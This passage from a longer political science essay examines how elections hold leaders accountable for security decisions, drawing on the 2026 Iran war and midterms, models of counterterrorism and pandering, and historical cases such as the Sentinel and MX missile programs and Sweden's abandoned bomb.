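Voters may also punish leaders for events that no leader could have prevented. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that people who are suffering vote against the government whether or not it is to blame, which they call blind retrospection. In their most famous example, sharks killed four people in New Jersey in July 1916 and frightened tourists away from its beaches. Achen and Bartels estimate that President Woodrow Wilson lost about three percentage points of the vote in the beach counties that November as a result. They also estimate that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet.

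Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall reexamined the shark case in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018). Using data on fatal attacks throughout American history, they found little evidence that the attacks hurt the president's party. In New Jersey, the estimated effect shrank when they analyzed the county results in other reasonable ways and corrected the town results for boundary changes. They also checked places and years without shark attacks and found that a drop as large as the one in Wilson's vote could easily arise by chance. Achen and Bartels defended their result, but it is now weak evidence that voters are irrational. Their findings on drought and flood cover many more elections and do not depend on the shark result.

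Even a real link between bad luck and votes would not prove that voters are irrational. Scott Ashworth, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Amanda Friedenberg show in *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2018) that voters can learn from a disaster how well an official prepared for it.

Suppose voters think there is a 60 percent chance that the mayor maintains the flood defenses well, and a 50 percent chance that the challenger would. In a dry year they learn nothing new and keep the mayor. In a very wet year, well-maintained defenses prevent serious damage 80 percent of the time, and badly maintained ones do so 40 percent of the time. If the town suffers serious damage, the chance that the mayor maintains the defenses well falls to 33 percent, and voters choose the challenger. If the defenses hold, that chance rises to 75 percent, and voters keep the mayor. In this example, mayors lose 36 percent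 of elections after very wet years and none after dry ones, even though voters don't blame them for the rain.

Real voters seem to take account of how officials respond to disasters. *Make It Rain?* (John Gasper and Andrew Reeves, 2011) found that presidents lost votes in places where they had turned down a governor's request for disaster aid, while the governors who had asked for it gained votes.

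Voters who judge leaders by results need some idea of what a competent official would have achieved. People know roughly what a levee is supposed to do, but if an advanced AI system caused a disaster, few voters could judge whether a more careful project would have avoided it.

### The Iran war and the 2026 midterms

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. American voters had a chance to judge the war in the November 3 elections, in which Republicans lost control of both houses of Congress.

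In NBC's exit poll, 34 percent of voters called the war crucial to their vote for Congress, 40 percent called it a major factor and 19 percent a minor one (MacKinnon 2026, *Iran conflict was 'crucial' factor in Republican rout*). Democrats won 63 percent of those who considered it crucial or major and 28 percent of everyone else (Thies 2026, *Iran War Was ‘Crucial Or Major’ Factor For 3 In 4 Voters*). The same poll found that 63 percent of voters thought military action was wrong, and 82 percent of them voted Democratic. Of the 37 percent who thought it was right, 91 percent voted Republican.

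Party loyalty could produce much the same numbers as a judgment on the war would. About 85 percent of voters chose the party that matched their opinion of the war, and most of them would probably have chosen it anyway. People who already disliked President Trump also had a reason to tell a pollster that his war was crucial. The president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterm elections since the Second World War, so Republicans would probably have lost some without the war.

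Voters whose party and opinion of the war conflicted are more informative. *Why Voters Backed Democrats in Midterm Blowout* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a CBS exit poll in which about a quarter of Republicans said the military action was wrong. The NBC figures imply that about one voter in ten disapproved of the war but still voted Republican. For these voters, other issues or party loyalty mattered more than the war.

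When pollsters asked about several issues, the economy usually came first. In the AP Voter Poll, about 4 in 10 voters named it the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). In October, about 8 in 10 voters had listed the economy or the cost of living among their top issues and about two-thirds the war, as Peoples and Sanders (2026) reported in *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington*. These results are consistent with the exit polls, because a voter can care most about prices and still consider a war crucial.

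The Vandenberg Coalition, a hawkish foreign policy group, commissioned a survey of 1,000 registered voters after the election. The cost of living was the most important issue to respondents, and Iran was one of several others, according to Newsroom America's *Poll* (2026). The war could also have lost Republicans votes by raising prices, but respondents blamed tariffs and corruption in Washington for the cost of living at least as much as they blamed the war.

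The war very probably hurt Republicans, but exit polls can't show by how much. A better estimate would need a factor that varied from place to place, as casualties did in the Iraq studies. Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for the defeat, while Trump said he would "do it again", according to ABC News' *Vance blames Iran war for Republicans' midterms defeat* (2026).

Unlike most secret programs, the war could still be changed when people voted. In October, about 7 in 10 voters wanted the next Congress to make ending it a top priority (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). By voting for the opposition, people could therefore both punish leaders for starting the war and try to stop it.

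### The strike on the school in Minab

Voters could easily connect the Iran war with the president who started it, but they found it much harder to judge the programs the military used to fight it. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven, a targeting system that uses AI, had helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. As of November 26, more than three weeks after the election, the Pentagon had still published no findings about the school.

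Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI for the strike. Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

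These accounts could all be partly true. The software may have worked as designed on information years out of date, or a person may have made the final decision but trusted the system's suggestion too much. AI may also have played no part in choosing this target. Everyone involved has an interest in the answer, since the companies want to protect their products and officials may prefer to blame a machine or another office.

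The campaign's speed alone does not show whether people reviewed targets carefully, because the time available for each target also depends on how many teams shared the work. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but if 100 teams shared them, each team would have had almost two and a half hours per target. Investigators would need to know what the system recommended, how old its information was, who reviewed the target and what happened to the warnings.

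Voters had none of these findings on election day. They could punish Republicans for a war in which children had died, but a vote against a Republican candidate was the same whether the voter blamed old intelligence, a careless commander or Maven, so the new Congress could not tell from the votes which of them to fix. The program began in 2017, during Trump's first term, and continued under President Biden, so both parties share responsibility for it. If the Pentagon publishes its findings in 2027, the next federal election will be in November 2028, when Trump cannot run.

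### Tracing a result to someone on the ballot

Voting on results can influence a program only if voters see the results before an election and can trace them to someone on the ballot. The mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons met the first condition but largely failed the second. Before the 2004 election, Americans knew that inspectors had not found the weapons of mass destruction that Bush had used to justify the war. In July of that year, the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the intelligence agencies had overstated much of the evidence. But the committee put off the question of how the administration had used that evidence, and published its main findings on it only in June 2008, Bush's last year in office. In November 2004, voters therefore had an official account of the agencies' mistakes but not of the president's. The CIA's director, George Tenet, was an appointee and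 had already resigned.

The results of an AGI project could be even harder to trace. Suppose the team continues the troubled training run, and a year later the finished model helps criminals break into several banks. Voters would see the break-ins, but investigators might need months to connect them to the model, and longer to discover that its testers had seen warning signs. By then the president who started the project might have left office. If the banks stayed safe, voters would not know whether the team had fixed the problem or been lucky.

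## How the expectation of being judged changes leaders' decisions

Leaders who worry about the next election may change a decision before anybody votes. If they often do, elections shape security policy as well as punish its failures, and they can influence even a decision that leaders have only two weeks to make. This influence is hard to observe, because a president who does what the public wants may fear the voters, agree with them, or have already persuaded them.

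### An experiment with Israeli legislators

For *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (2019), Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo surveyed current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, in 2015. Everyone read that ten armed terrorists had come through a tunnel near the Lebanese border to take hostages, and that Israel's security establishment was divided over whether to attack their bases in Lebanon. The only difference was that some politicians read that more than 75 percent of voters wanted an attack, while others read that more than 75 percent opposed one.

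The legislators were more willing to use force when the public favored it. They also believed a government would suffer serious political damage if it defied public opinion. The questionnaire covered both going to war against the public's wishes and refusing a war the public wanted, so fear of voters could push a government toward war or away from it.

According to the study's *Supplementary Information*, 87 of the 288 people contacted took part, and only 24 percent of them, or about 21 people, were sitting members. Former members faced no real election. Some may have followed the public because they thought a democracy should do so, or because they thought a war without public support would fail. The experiment is therefore good evidence that public opinion influences politicians, but weaker evidence that fear of losing office is the reason.

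The imaginary crisis was also very public, with extensive media coverage, demonstrations, and clear polls. Someone deciding about a classified program has to guess what voters would think if they knew about it.

In separate surveys, Tomz and colleagues asked Israeli and American citizens to choose between invented parties or candidates. Security policy affected their choices as much as economic and religious policy did, and far more than gender, race or experience. Politicians therefore have good reason to think voters care about security. But the Israeli survey described security policy only on a scale from "definitely dovish" to "definitely hawkish", which is a general outlook rather than a position on any program.

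### Wars and the election calendar

Andrew Payne's *War on the Ballot* (2023) examines how American presidents made decisions during the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. Payne compares the option a president thought best for the war with the one he thought safest for the next election, and looks for signs that electoral concerns changed the president's choice. A president may delay an unpopular decision until after the vote, or choose a weaker version if he can't wait. He may also act more aggressively than he thinks wise because voters seem to want it, or feel bound by a promise from his last campaign.

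By the spring of 2006, George W. Bush had concluded that his strategy in Iraq was failing, but in a June poll only 6 percent of Americans wanted to send more troops. The administration did not begin a formal review until November, after the midterm elections. In January 2007 Bush announced that he would send more troops, and almost 30,000 eventually went. Payne estimates in the Modern War Institute's *How Domestic Politics Affects Military Strategy* that concern about the midterms delayed the decision by at least six months.

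Bush could not run for president again, so this is evidence that fear of the voters can still influence a president in his final term, through concern for his party. But that fear changed the timing of his decision more than its content. After voters gave control of Congress to the Democrats, most of whom wanted to reduce the number of troops, Bush increased it.

Bush gave a different reason for waiting, writing that he had not wanted Americans to think he was making national security decisions for political reasons. Fordham (2020), in *Article Review 146*, observes that leaders can easily give such explanations to themselves as well as to others, which makes their motives hard to establish even from memoirs and interviews. Fordham also suggests that the troop increase may have been a gamble, since a party that expects voters to punish it for a failing war has little to lose by taking a large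 risk to rescue the war effort.

Barack Obama's withdrawal from Iraq is a clearer case of steering. He had promised in 2008 to bring combat troops home within 16 months. Soon after taking office, he extended the deadline to 18 months and agreed to keep 35,000 to 50,000 troops in Iraq after that (Payne, 2020, *Bringing the boys back home*). These troops were to "advise and assist" instead of fight. An adviser to the American commander later remarked that they were the same soldiers on a different mission.

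Obama became less flexible as the 2012 election approached. In 2011 the new commander in Iraq asked to keep 20,000 to 24,000 troops there after the end of the year. Pentagon officials warned him that the White House would never accept so many. In May Obama provisionally approved 10,000, but by the end of the year all the troops had left. Administration officials later said this was because Iraq's parliament had not approved the legal agreement the troops needed. Michèle Flournoy, then a senior Pentagon official, told Payne that this was an excuse for a policy choice. In 2014 Obama sent troops back without such an agreement.

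Obama's promise to withdraw troops from Iraq influenced him partly because voters could easily check it. They could find out how many troops were there much more easily than whether those troops were fighting or advising, and he had more freedom over what the troops did than over whether they stayed.

Sometimes a leader only needs to delay bad news until after an election. In March 1964 Lyndon Johnson told his national security adviser that he had to win an election before anyone could make a decision about Vietnam, according to *War on the Ballot Review*. He sent large numbers of combat troops there the following year. On August 3, 1972, Richard Nixon told Henry Kissinger that South Vietnam would probably never survive, but that its collapse before November could lose him the election. Kissinger wanted a settlement that would hold for a year or two, after which he thought nobody would care.

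The Lowy Institute's *When war planning politics collide*, a review of Payne's book, replies that elections did eventually constrain both Nixon and Bush in their second terms. That is a fair defense of elections as a check on long wars, but eventual constraint is less reassuring when a decision can't be reversed.

Fear of voters can also lead presidents to choose policies that voters are less likely to notice. Payne expects presidents who want to avoid an unpopular deployment to consider special forces, drones, cyber operations or covert sabotage. These put fewer Americans at risk, and voters may never hear of them. John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, told Payne that drones fitted Obama's promise to reduce American involvement in foreign wars, though he did not think they could replace troops on the ground. If voters punish presidents only for what voters can see, presidents may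 fight fewer open wars and run more secret programs.

### When public attention widens the gap

Di Lonardo and Dragu (2025), in *When salience undermines representation*, use a mathematical model to show that officials can follow voters' wishes on counterterrorism less closely when voters care more about the issue. In their model, voters see whether an attack occurs but not what the government did to prevent one.

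Let *p* be how far the government's counterterrorism measures go, with zero meaning no measures at all. A higher *p* lowers the chance of an attack but costs society more, for example in lost privacy. Let *s* be the benefit of avoiding an attack. Voters want the government to increase *p* until a little more would cost as much as it gained:

fall in the chance of an attack × *s* = rise in cost

The incumbent values safety and liberty exactly as voters do, but also wants to be re-elected. Let *r* be the value of re-election to the incumbent, and Δ (delta) the difference between the chance of re-election without an attack and the chance after one. Preventing an attack is therefore worth an extra Δ × *r* to the incumbent, who increases *p* until:

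fall in the chance of an attack × (*s* + Δ*r*) = rise in cost

Suppose the chance of an attack is 0.5 − 0.1*p*, where *p* is how far the security measures go. The measures impose a burden of *p*²/2, and the harm from an attack, *s*, is 10. Raising *p* slightly reduces expected harm by 0.1 × 10 = 1 per unit and adds *p* per unit to the burden, so voters want *p* to be 1. If re-election is worth 20 to the incumbent and an attack would reduce the chance of it by 25 percentage points, the incumbent sets *p* at 0.1 × (10 + 0.25 × 20) = 1.5. If an attack would reduce that chance by 50 points, the incumbent sets *p* at 2.

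| Policy | *p* | Chance of an attack | Expected harm from attacks | Cost of measures | Total loss to voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 0 | 50% | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| What voters want | 1.0 | 40% | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Incumbent, Δ = 0.25 | 1.5 | 35% | 3.5 | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| Incumbent, Δ = 0.5 | 2.0 | 30% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

In the last row, attacks are less likely than under any other policy, but voters are no better off than if the government had done nothing. The burden of the extra measures cancels out the benefit of the extra safety.

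An incumbent loses votes after an attack because it makes voters doubt the incumbent's competence, as serious flood damage does with the mayor. Voters in this model know that incumbents go too far, and they take that into account when they judge a year without attacks. But an incumbent who secretly eased off would get no credit, because voters would not see the change. The only electoral effect would be a higher chance of losing votes over an attack.

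When voters pay more attention to terrorism, an attack affects more votes, so Δ rises. The policy voters want stays the same, because they value safety and liberty as they did before. In a simple version of the model, raising the weight of terrorism in the voting decision from a third to a half roughly doubles Δ, which is about the difference between the last two rows of the table.

The result depends heavily on secrecy. If voters could see the measures, a safe year under a very harsh policy would impress them less, and the incumbent would gain much less by going too far. The result also depends on officials bearing the same burden as everyone else. Suppose the measures burden the official twice as much as voters, perhaps because they anger important allies. Without an election, the official would set *p* at 0.5, half of what voters want. With Δ at 0.25, *p* rises to 0.75, and with Δ at 0.5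 it reaches 1, which is what voters want. More attention therefore helps when officials would otherwise do too little, until it pushes them past the voters' ideal.

Di Lonardo and Dragu think their model helps explain why Obama criticized aggressive surveillance before the 2008 election but supported and renewed it as president. That is plausible, but he also gained access to secret intelligence when he took office. Since this may have changed his mind, the example is consistent with their model but doesn't test it.

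The Israeli election results showed that not every government loses votes after an attack. *The Partisan Politics of Counterterrorism* (Di Lonardo) models voters who doubt that the left will be tough on terrorism. In the model, left-wing governments respond more aggressively than right-wing ones to prove that voters can trust them. Attacks damage the reputation of left-wing governments and improve that of right-wing ones, so the pressure to overreact falls mainly on the left.

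Harsher measures may not make people safer. Dragu and Polborn, in *The Rule of Law in the Fight against Terrorism* (2014), consider communities whose members might report a plot to the police. Suppose tougher surveillance directly lowers the chance of an attack by 5 percentage points, but also makes people less willing to help, which raises the chance by 8. The government would do better to hold back. But if surveillance is secret, the community can't see whether the government is holding back, so restraint doesn't make people more willing to help. The government therefore chooses tougher surveillance for the 5-point reduction, and the community, expecting this, helps less.

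A known legal limit on surveillance can solve the problem, because the community can rely on it without seeing what the agencies do. Dragu and Polborn found that stronger electoral pressure can reduce security when the government can choose any policy, but increases it when such a limit exists. This finding counters the common argument that leaders don't need legal limits in a crisis because voters will punish them if they misuse their powers.

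### Measures voters can see

In *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror*, Bueno de Mesquita (2007) found that electoral pressure leads governments to spend more on visible security measures than is best for society. Visible measures, such as guards at an airport, protect against a particular kind of attack, while hidden measures, such as an informant inside a terrorist group, work against many kinds.

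Suppose a terrorist group can attack any of ten equally attractive targets, one of which is an airport. If guards make the airport perfectly safe, the group can choose another target, and the chance of an attack may hardly fall. An informant could help prevent an attack on any of the ten. But voters see the guards every time they fly, and they may never learn that the informant exists. A government that can afford only the guards or the informant gains more votes by choosing the guards, even if it knows the informant would save more lives.

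The problem is worse when terrorists can choose from more kinds of attack, because each visible defense then protects against a smaller share of them. It also worsens when leaders care less than voters do about preventing terrorism, or care more about using public money for their own benefit. Voters have good reason to demand visible measures from such leaders, since they can't check whether money for hidden work was well spent.

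Di Lonardo and Dragu expect electoral pressure to make hidden measures too strong, while Bueno de Mesquita expects it to leave them underfunded. Their conclusions differ partly because voters see different things in the two models. Officials whose measures are all hidden can win votes only through results, so they do whatever prevents attacks, but if some measures are visible, officials can win votes just by being seen to act. I expect visible measures to matter more where attacks are rare, because voters can learn very little about the hidden work from a few years without attacks.

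The models also have opposite implications for how much leaders should want to stay in office. In Bueno de Mesquita's model, voters can reduce the distortion by making re-election more valuable, for example by demanding less on other issues. In the worked example above, doubling the value of re-election from 20 to 40 has the same effect as doubling Δ and moves the incumbent further from what voters want. The difference comes from what leaders would do without an election. Leaders who care too little about security need a stronger reason to work on it, but that added incentive may push leaders who already care as much as voters do away from what voters want.

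### Doing what is popular

Leaders may know more than the public about a security threat, and voters might want them to act on that knowledge. A leader who follows public opinion against their own better information is pandering. *Leadership and Pandering* (Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts, 2001) models when a president seeking re-election will do this. Whether the president panders depends largely on how likely voters are to learn the consequences of the decision before the election.

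Suppose most voters want the president to shut down a weapons program, but secret intelligence makes the president 70 percent confident that keeping it is right. If voters learn before the election which choice was right, a president who chose correctly has an 80 percent chance of re-election, and one who chose wrongly has a 20 percent chance. If they don't learn, the president has a 60 percent chance after shutting the program down and a 40 percent chance after keeping it.

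A president who cares only about re-election and is certain that voters won't learn the result will shut the program down, because that gives a 60 percent chance of re-election, compared with 40 percent for keeping it. If voters are certain to learn the result, keeping the program gives a 62 percent chance, compared with 38 percent for shutting it down. The two choices give the same chance of re-election when voters have about a 45 percent chance of learning the result. Below that, the president will shut down a program that is probably worth keeping.

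According to the website of Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB 2011), a president who takes the popular side needs less evidence to satisfy voters. Agreeing with voters is therefore safer when they are unlikely to discover who was right.

Secrecy can therefore encourage pandering or prevent it, depending on what the government keeps secret. In the example, voters can see whether the program is still running but may not see whether it was needed. If the program's existence were also secret, the president could not win votes by shutting it down, so he or she would have no reason to pander. Secrecy of this kind prevents the distortion only by removing the influence of public opinion on the decision.

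Pandering is most tempting in a close race. A president who is far ahead can lose some votes and still win, and one who is far behind may need to take a risk. Canes-Wrone and Shotts later found some support for this in the behavior of real presidents. Those with approval ratings well above or below average were the most likely to take unpopular positions, according to Newswise's *Presidential Responsiveness in Election Year Politics* (2004). Presidents also followed public opinion most closely when they would soon face re-election.

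Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts also found that a president may sometimes gain from a policy that is both unpopular and bad for voters, so an unpopular decision does not prove that a leader is acting on better information.

### Secrets that might leak

Payne points out that secret operations carry some electoral risk, though less than open ones, so officials may still have reason to fear the consequences. In 1993, a special forces raid in Mogadishu, the capital of Somalia, turned into a battle in which 18 American soldiers died, and the political consequences were far larger than the military ones.

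The strength of this deterrent depends on how likely a leak is and how much it would hurt the leader's chance of re-election. Suppose again that re-election is worth 20 to a leader, and that a leak about an unpopular secret decision would lower the chance of it by 30 percentage points. If a leak were certain, the leader's expected loss would be 6. If a dozen people know the secret and each has a 1 percent chance a year of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of a leak within two years is about 21 percent. With an election two years away, the expected loss is then about 1.3, so a leader who expects to gain 2 from the decision will go ahead.

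If 1,000 people know, a leak within two years is almost certain, and the same leader will hold back. Fear of leaks can therefore seriously constrain a large program, but it has much less effect on a decision known only to a few people. A leader can also weaken this constraint by telling fewer people. If only four people know, the expected loss falls to about 0.5, and some of the people left out may be those who would have objected.

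Elections usually influence open decisions most when they are soon. A secret decision can be influenced less by an election that is soon than by a distant one, because the secret has less time to come out. If the election is two months away, the chance that one of the dozen people who know will leak before it is only 2 percent, and the expected loss falls to about 0.1. A leak after the election could still hurt the leader's party at the next one, but the leader may have retired by then.

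These numbers are invented, and a real leader might fear a leak more than the odds justify. How many votes a leader loses also depends on what the leak reveals. In Myrick's experiments, people largely forgave secrecy when the operation succeeded, so leaders have most to fear from leaks about failures. A leader who is confident that a risky program will work may not worry much about a leak.

For fear of a leak to steer officials toward what voters want, the officials must also know what voters want. In *Politicians are better at estimating public opinion* (2024), Butler, Walgrave and colleagues asked 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland to estimate how many people supported specific policies, such as banning the most polluting cars from cities. The researchers then compared the estimates with surveys of citizens.

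On average, the politicians correctly identified the majority's side 66 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing. They did better on issues they thought mattered to voters, but whether an issue actually mattered to voters made much less difference. Butler and colleagues combined these two measures with a third, how much the politicians themselves cared about the issue. They estimated that the chance of a correct answer was 38 percent when all three were at their lowest and 77 percent when all three were at their highest.

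A politician trying to follow the majority would succeed about three times as often as they failed at 77 percent accuracy, but would fail more often than not at 38 percent. The association may not be causal, but it fits the idea that politicians try harder to learn what voters want when they expect voters to hold them to account.

Butler and colleagues chose policies that were not too technical and that people had recently debated in public. Officials would probably judge public opinion less accurately on a classified program, because voters have formed no opinion of it and nobody can poll them about it. Their errors may also run in a consistent direction. Butler and colleagues cite earlier research finding that politicians often think the public is more right-wing than it is. If that is true of security policy too, an official trying to do what voters would want may approve harsher measures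 than they would accept.

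## When a technical security question becomes an election issue

Officials have little reason to fear voters over an issue that won't affect how anyone votes. Most Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies, yet in 2026 hardly any named AI as their most important issue.

Salience is the weight voters give an issue when they decide how to vote, which can differ from how much they know about it or how firm their opinions are. A retired radar engineer with expert knowledge and firm opinions on missile defense may still vote based on taxes, while a family living beside a planned missile site may vote solely on that issue without knowing anything about radar.

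Suppose a voter rates one candidate 10 points better on the economy and the other 30 points better on AI safety. If the voter gives the economy 90 percent of the weight and AI safety 10 percent, the first candidate leads by 9 points to 3. Once the weight on AI safety passes 25 percent, the voter switches to the second candidate, without having learned anything new or changed either rating.

Salience is hard to measure. Pollsters often ask people to name the most important problem facing the country. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that the answers mostly reflect how badly things are going, even when pollsters ask about the most important "issue" instead. Someone who cares deeply about nuclear war may not mention it in a quiet year. People also name what politicians are talking about. Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience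 in British elections*, found that respondents in the 2005 election often named the campaign's prominent issues as the most important without being especially knowledgeable about them.

Asking people how important each issue is to them personally has not worked much better. Niemi and Bartels (1985), in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, tried several versions of the question in surveys from 1979 and 1980. The answers added little or nothing to explanations of how people voted. Polls about what mattered in an election are therefore weak evidence unless other evidence supports them.

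### Linking a cost to an official

In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold explains that a legislator has to worry about a policy's costs only if voters notice them, connect them with something the government did, and connect that action with their own legislator. Arnold calls such effects traceable. Voters notice an effect more easily if it is large, comes soon after the decision, and falls on people who live near one another, as with a missile base next to a suburb. A badly chosen safety threshold for an AI model has none of these features, at least until something goes wrong.

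In Arnold's account, legislators also worry about voters who are paying no attention, because a challenger could run advertisements about the policy at the next election. The advertisements only need a plausible link between the policy and something voters dislike. In 2026 many Americans blamed data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, for higher electricity bills. But in March Transformer, a newsletter about AI politics, described a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that blamed sharp increases in a 13-state electricity market mostly on poor market design. A legislator who approved a data center could lose votes over those bills even if SemiAnalysis is right.

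Legislators can also make it harder for voters to trace a harmful decision to any one member. Closing a military base hurts one district badly, so members of Congress used to protect one another's bases. In 1988 Congress gave the job of choosing bases to an independent commission and allowed itself only to accept or reject the whole list. Members could then tell voters they had opposed closing the local base, and it would still close.

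Organized groups tend to get their way when voters pay little attention to an issue, according to Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). The book studies the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. When public attention was low, company managers usually got the rules they wanted, because they knew the subject better than politicians, who had few votes to gain by learning it. Managers lost much of this advantage when an issue became prominent, because politicians could then win votes by opposing them.

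Takeover law is very different from weapons design, but military contractors and AI companies have the same advantage in expertise. Secrecy increases that advantage because fewer outsiders can check what the experts tell officials.

### Defense budgets

Public opinion affects security policy most clearly through the total defense budget. In *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, Bartels (1991) compared House members' 1981 votes on the defense budget with what their constituents had wanted during the 1980 campaign. He estimated that public demand for more defense spending added almost $17 billion, or about 10 percent, to the Pentagon's fiscal 1982 appropriation.

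This is a large effect on a decision that was still open, but fear of defeat may not explain much of it. Bartels calculated that less than $1 billion in total came from members being especially responsive in districts where the seat had changed parties, the race had been close, or Reagan had been a strong influence. Members in safe seats also followed local opinion, perhaps because they shared it or wanted to keep their seats safe. Matsusaka also found no difference between close and safe districts in state legislatures.

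Opinion also responds to spending. Christopher Wlezien described this in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). Let *P\** be the amount of spending the public wants, *P* the amount the government spends, and *R* the change the public asks for:

*R* = *P\** − *P*

If people want the government to spend $300 billion and it spends $250 billion, they ask for $50 billion more. If spending then rises to $290 billion, they ask for only $10 billion more, and at $310 billion they want a cut, even though their preferred level hasn't changed. Wlezien found that support for more defense spending fell after appropriations rose, even when he accounted for changes in Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union.

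Reagan's buildup shows how quickly this can happen. In early 1981 about half of Americans told Gallup the country was spending too little on defense, but by November 1982 only about one in six thought so. The deep recession of those years probably contributed by making all spending harder to afford.

Congress cannot determine from a preference for more defense spending which weapons to buy, though. Reagan used part of the increase to revive the B-1 bomber, which Carter had canceled, and other parts paid for classified aircraft.

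### Missile defense near the suburbs

In September 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a system of nuclear-armed interceptors meant to stop a small Chinese missile attack. The physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin argued in *Scientific American* in March 1968 that an attacker could defeat such a system with decoys and other inexpensive countermeasures, but Congress still funded it.

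Opposition grew much faster once people learned where the interceptors would go. The Army planned sites near Boston, Chicago, Seattle and other cities. Scientists from Argonne National Laboratory, who lived in the Chicago suburbs, warned their neighbors that a warhead might explode by accident. In January 1969 more than a thousand people came to a stormy public meeting in Reading, Massachusetts. Eight days later the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, stopped work on the sites.

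In March President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which kept much the same technology but moved it to thinly populated states to protect American missile fields instead. That August an amendment to stop Safeguard failed in the Senate on a 50 to 50 vote. The House voted to close Safeguard's only completed site in October 1975, a day after it became fully operational. By then a treaty allowed each country only one site, and Soviet missiles with several warheads could have overwhelmed that site.

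Nixon moved the interceptors away from the cities mainly because of pressure from members of Congress who were worried by the protests. The protests peaked about three months after the 1968 election, so nobody had voted on the sites. Nixon also had a strategic reason, since protecting missiles was easier than protecting cities and less likely to alarm the Soviet Union.

### The MX in Utah and Nevada

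The MX was a large missile with ten warheads. American planners feared that the Soviet Union could destroy missiles in fixed silos, so in 1979 President Carter decided to move 200 MX missiles secretly among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Utah and Nevada. An attacker who did not know where the missiles were would have to hit every shelter.

Ranchers, environmental groups and Native Americans objected to the loss of land and water. In May 1981 the leaders of the Mormon church, to which most people in Utah belonged, also opposed the plan. Reagan dropped it that October. Congress rejected his first permanent alternative, which would have packed the silos close together in Wyoming. It eventually allowed 50 missiles in existing silos there.

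Votes alone don't explain Reagan's decision well. He had won Utah with 73 percent of the vote in 1980 and Nevada with 62 percent, and was in little danger of losing either. But Senator Paul Laxalt of Nevada was a close friend who had run his campaign, so local objections reached him easily. The shelters would have cost tens of billions of dollars, and Reagan argued that the Soviet Union could build enough warheads to hit them all. Local opposition, cost and strategy all favored the same decision, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

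Opponents changed the missile's location and helped reduce the number from 200 to 50, but its basic design stayed the same. The new location defeated the purpose of the original plan, because the missiles went into the kind of fixed silos that planners had considered too vulnerable.

### Voting for a freeze and for Reagan

The nuclear freeze movement wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. In November 1982 voters in nine states considered advisory freeze measures and approved all except Arizona's. In May 1983 the House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected a freeze that fall.

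Polls usually found that at least 70 percent of Americans favored a nuclear freeze. In 1984 the Democratic presidential candidate, Walter Mondale, supported one and Reagan opposed it. Reagan won 49 states, so millions of people must have wanted a freeze and voted for the candidate who was against it. The economy was growing fast, and many voters trusted Reagan more to deal with the Soviet Union.

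The movement did not stop the development of any major American nuclear weapon. It may have influenced diplomacy. Reagan opened talks on long-range missiles in June 1982, while the movement was growing, and he spoke much more about avoiding nuclear war as the 1984 election approached. But European allies were also pressing him to negotiate, and the largest agreements came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985.

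A ballot measure covers one issue, so people could vote for the nuclear freeze in 1982 without giving up anything else they wanted, which they could not do when they chose a president.

### How Sweden gave up the bomb

Sweden debated whether to have nuclear weapons at all. The government had begun secret research in 1945, and in 1954 the head of the armed forces publicly called for a Swedish bomb. Tage Erlander, the Social Democratic prime minister, was at first inclined to agree. But his party's women's federation opposed the idea, and he feared that a decision either way would split the party.

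He therefore postponed it. In 1958 parliament allowed research on protection against nuclear weapons but not a program to build them. Public opinion, which had been closely divided in 1957, turned heavily against the bomb over the next decade. In 1968 Sweden formally gave up the option and signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The Social Democrats led the government throughout, so voters did not stop the program by changing the party in power. Elections probably mattered because Erlander feared a party split, which could have cost the Social Democrats their majority. Cost and strategy also mattered. The military would have had to give up aircraft and other conventional weapons to pay for a bomb, and Swedish leaders increasingly expected the United States to help if the Soviet Union attacked.

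Voters had much less influence over the research. In 1985 the magazine *Ny Teknik* reported that scientists had continued to work on bomb design in the name of protection, although a later government inquiry disputed that they had broken parliament's rules. Parliament could forbid a weapon far more easily than it could tell which experiments were meant to produce one, because researchers need to know how a bomb might work to study its effects.

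### AI before the 2026 midterms

In the summer of 2026, AI looked like another issue on which Americans had opinions that would not affect their votes. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) found that only 1 percent of likely voters called it the biggest issue facing the country, and another 3 percent put it second. When Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November, 6 percent named AI or data centers and 93 percent named the cost of living.

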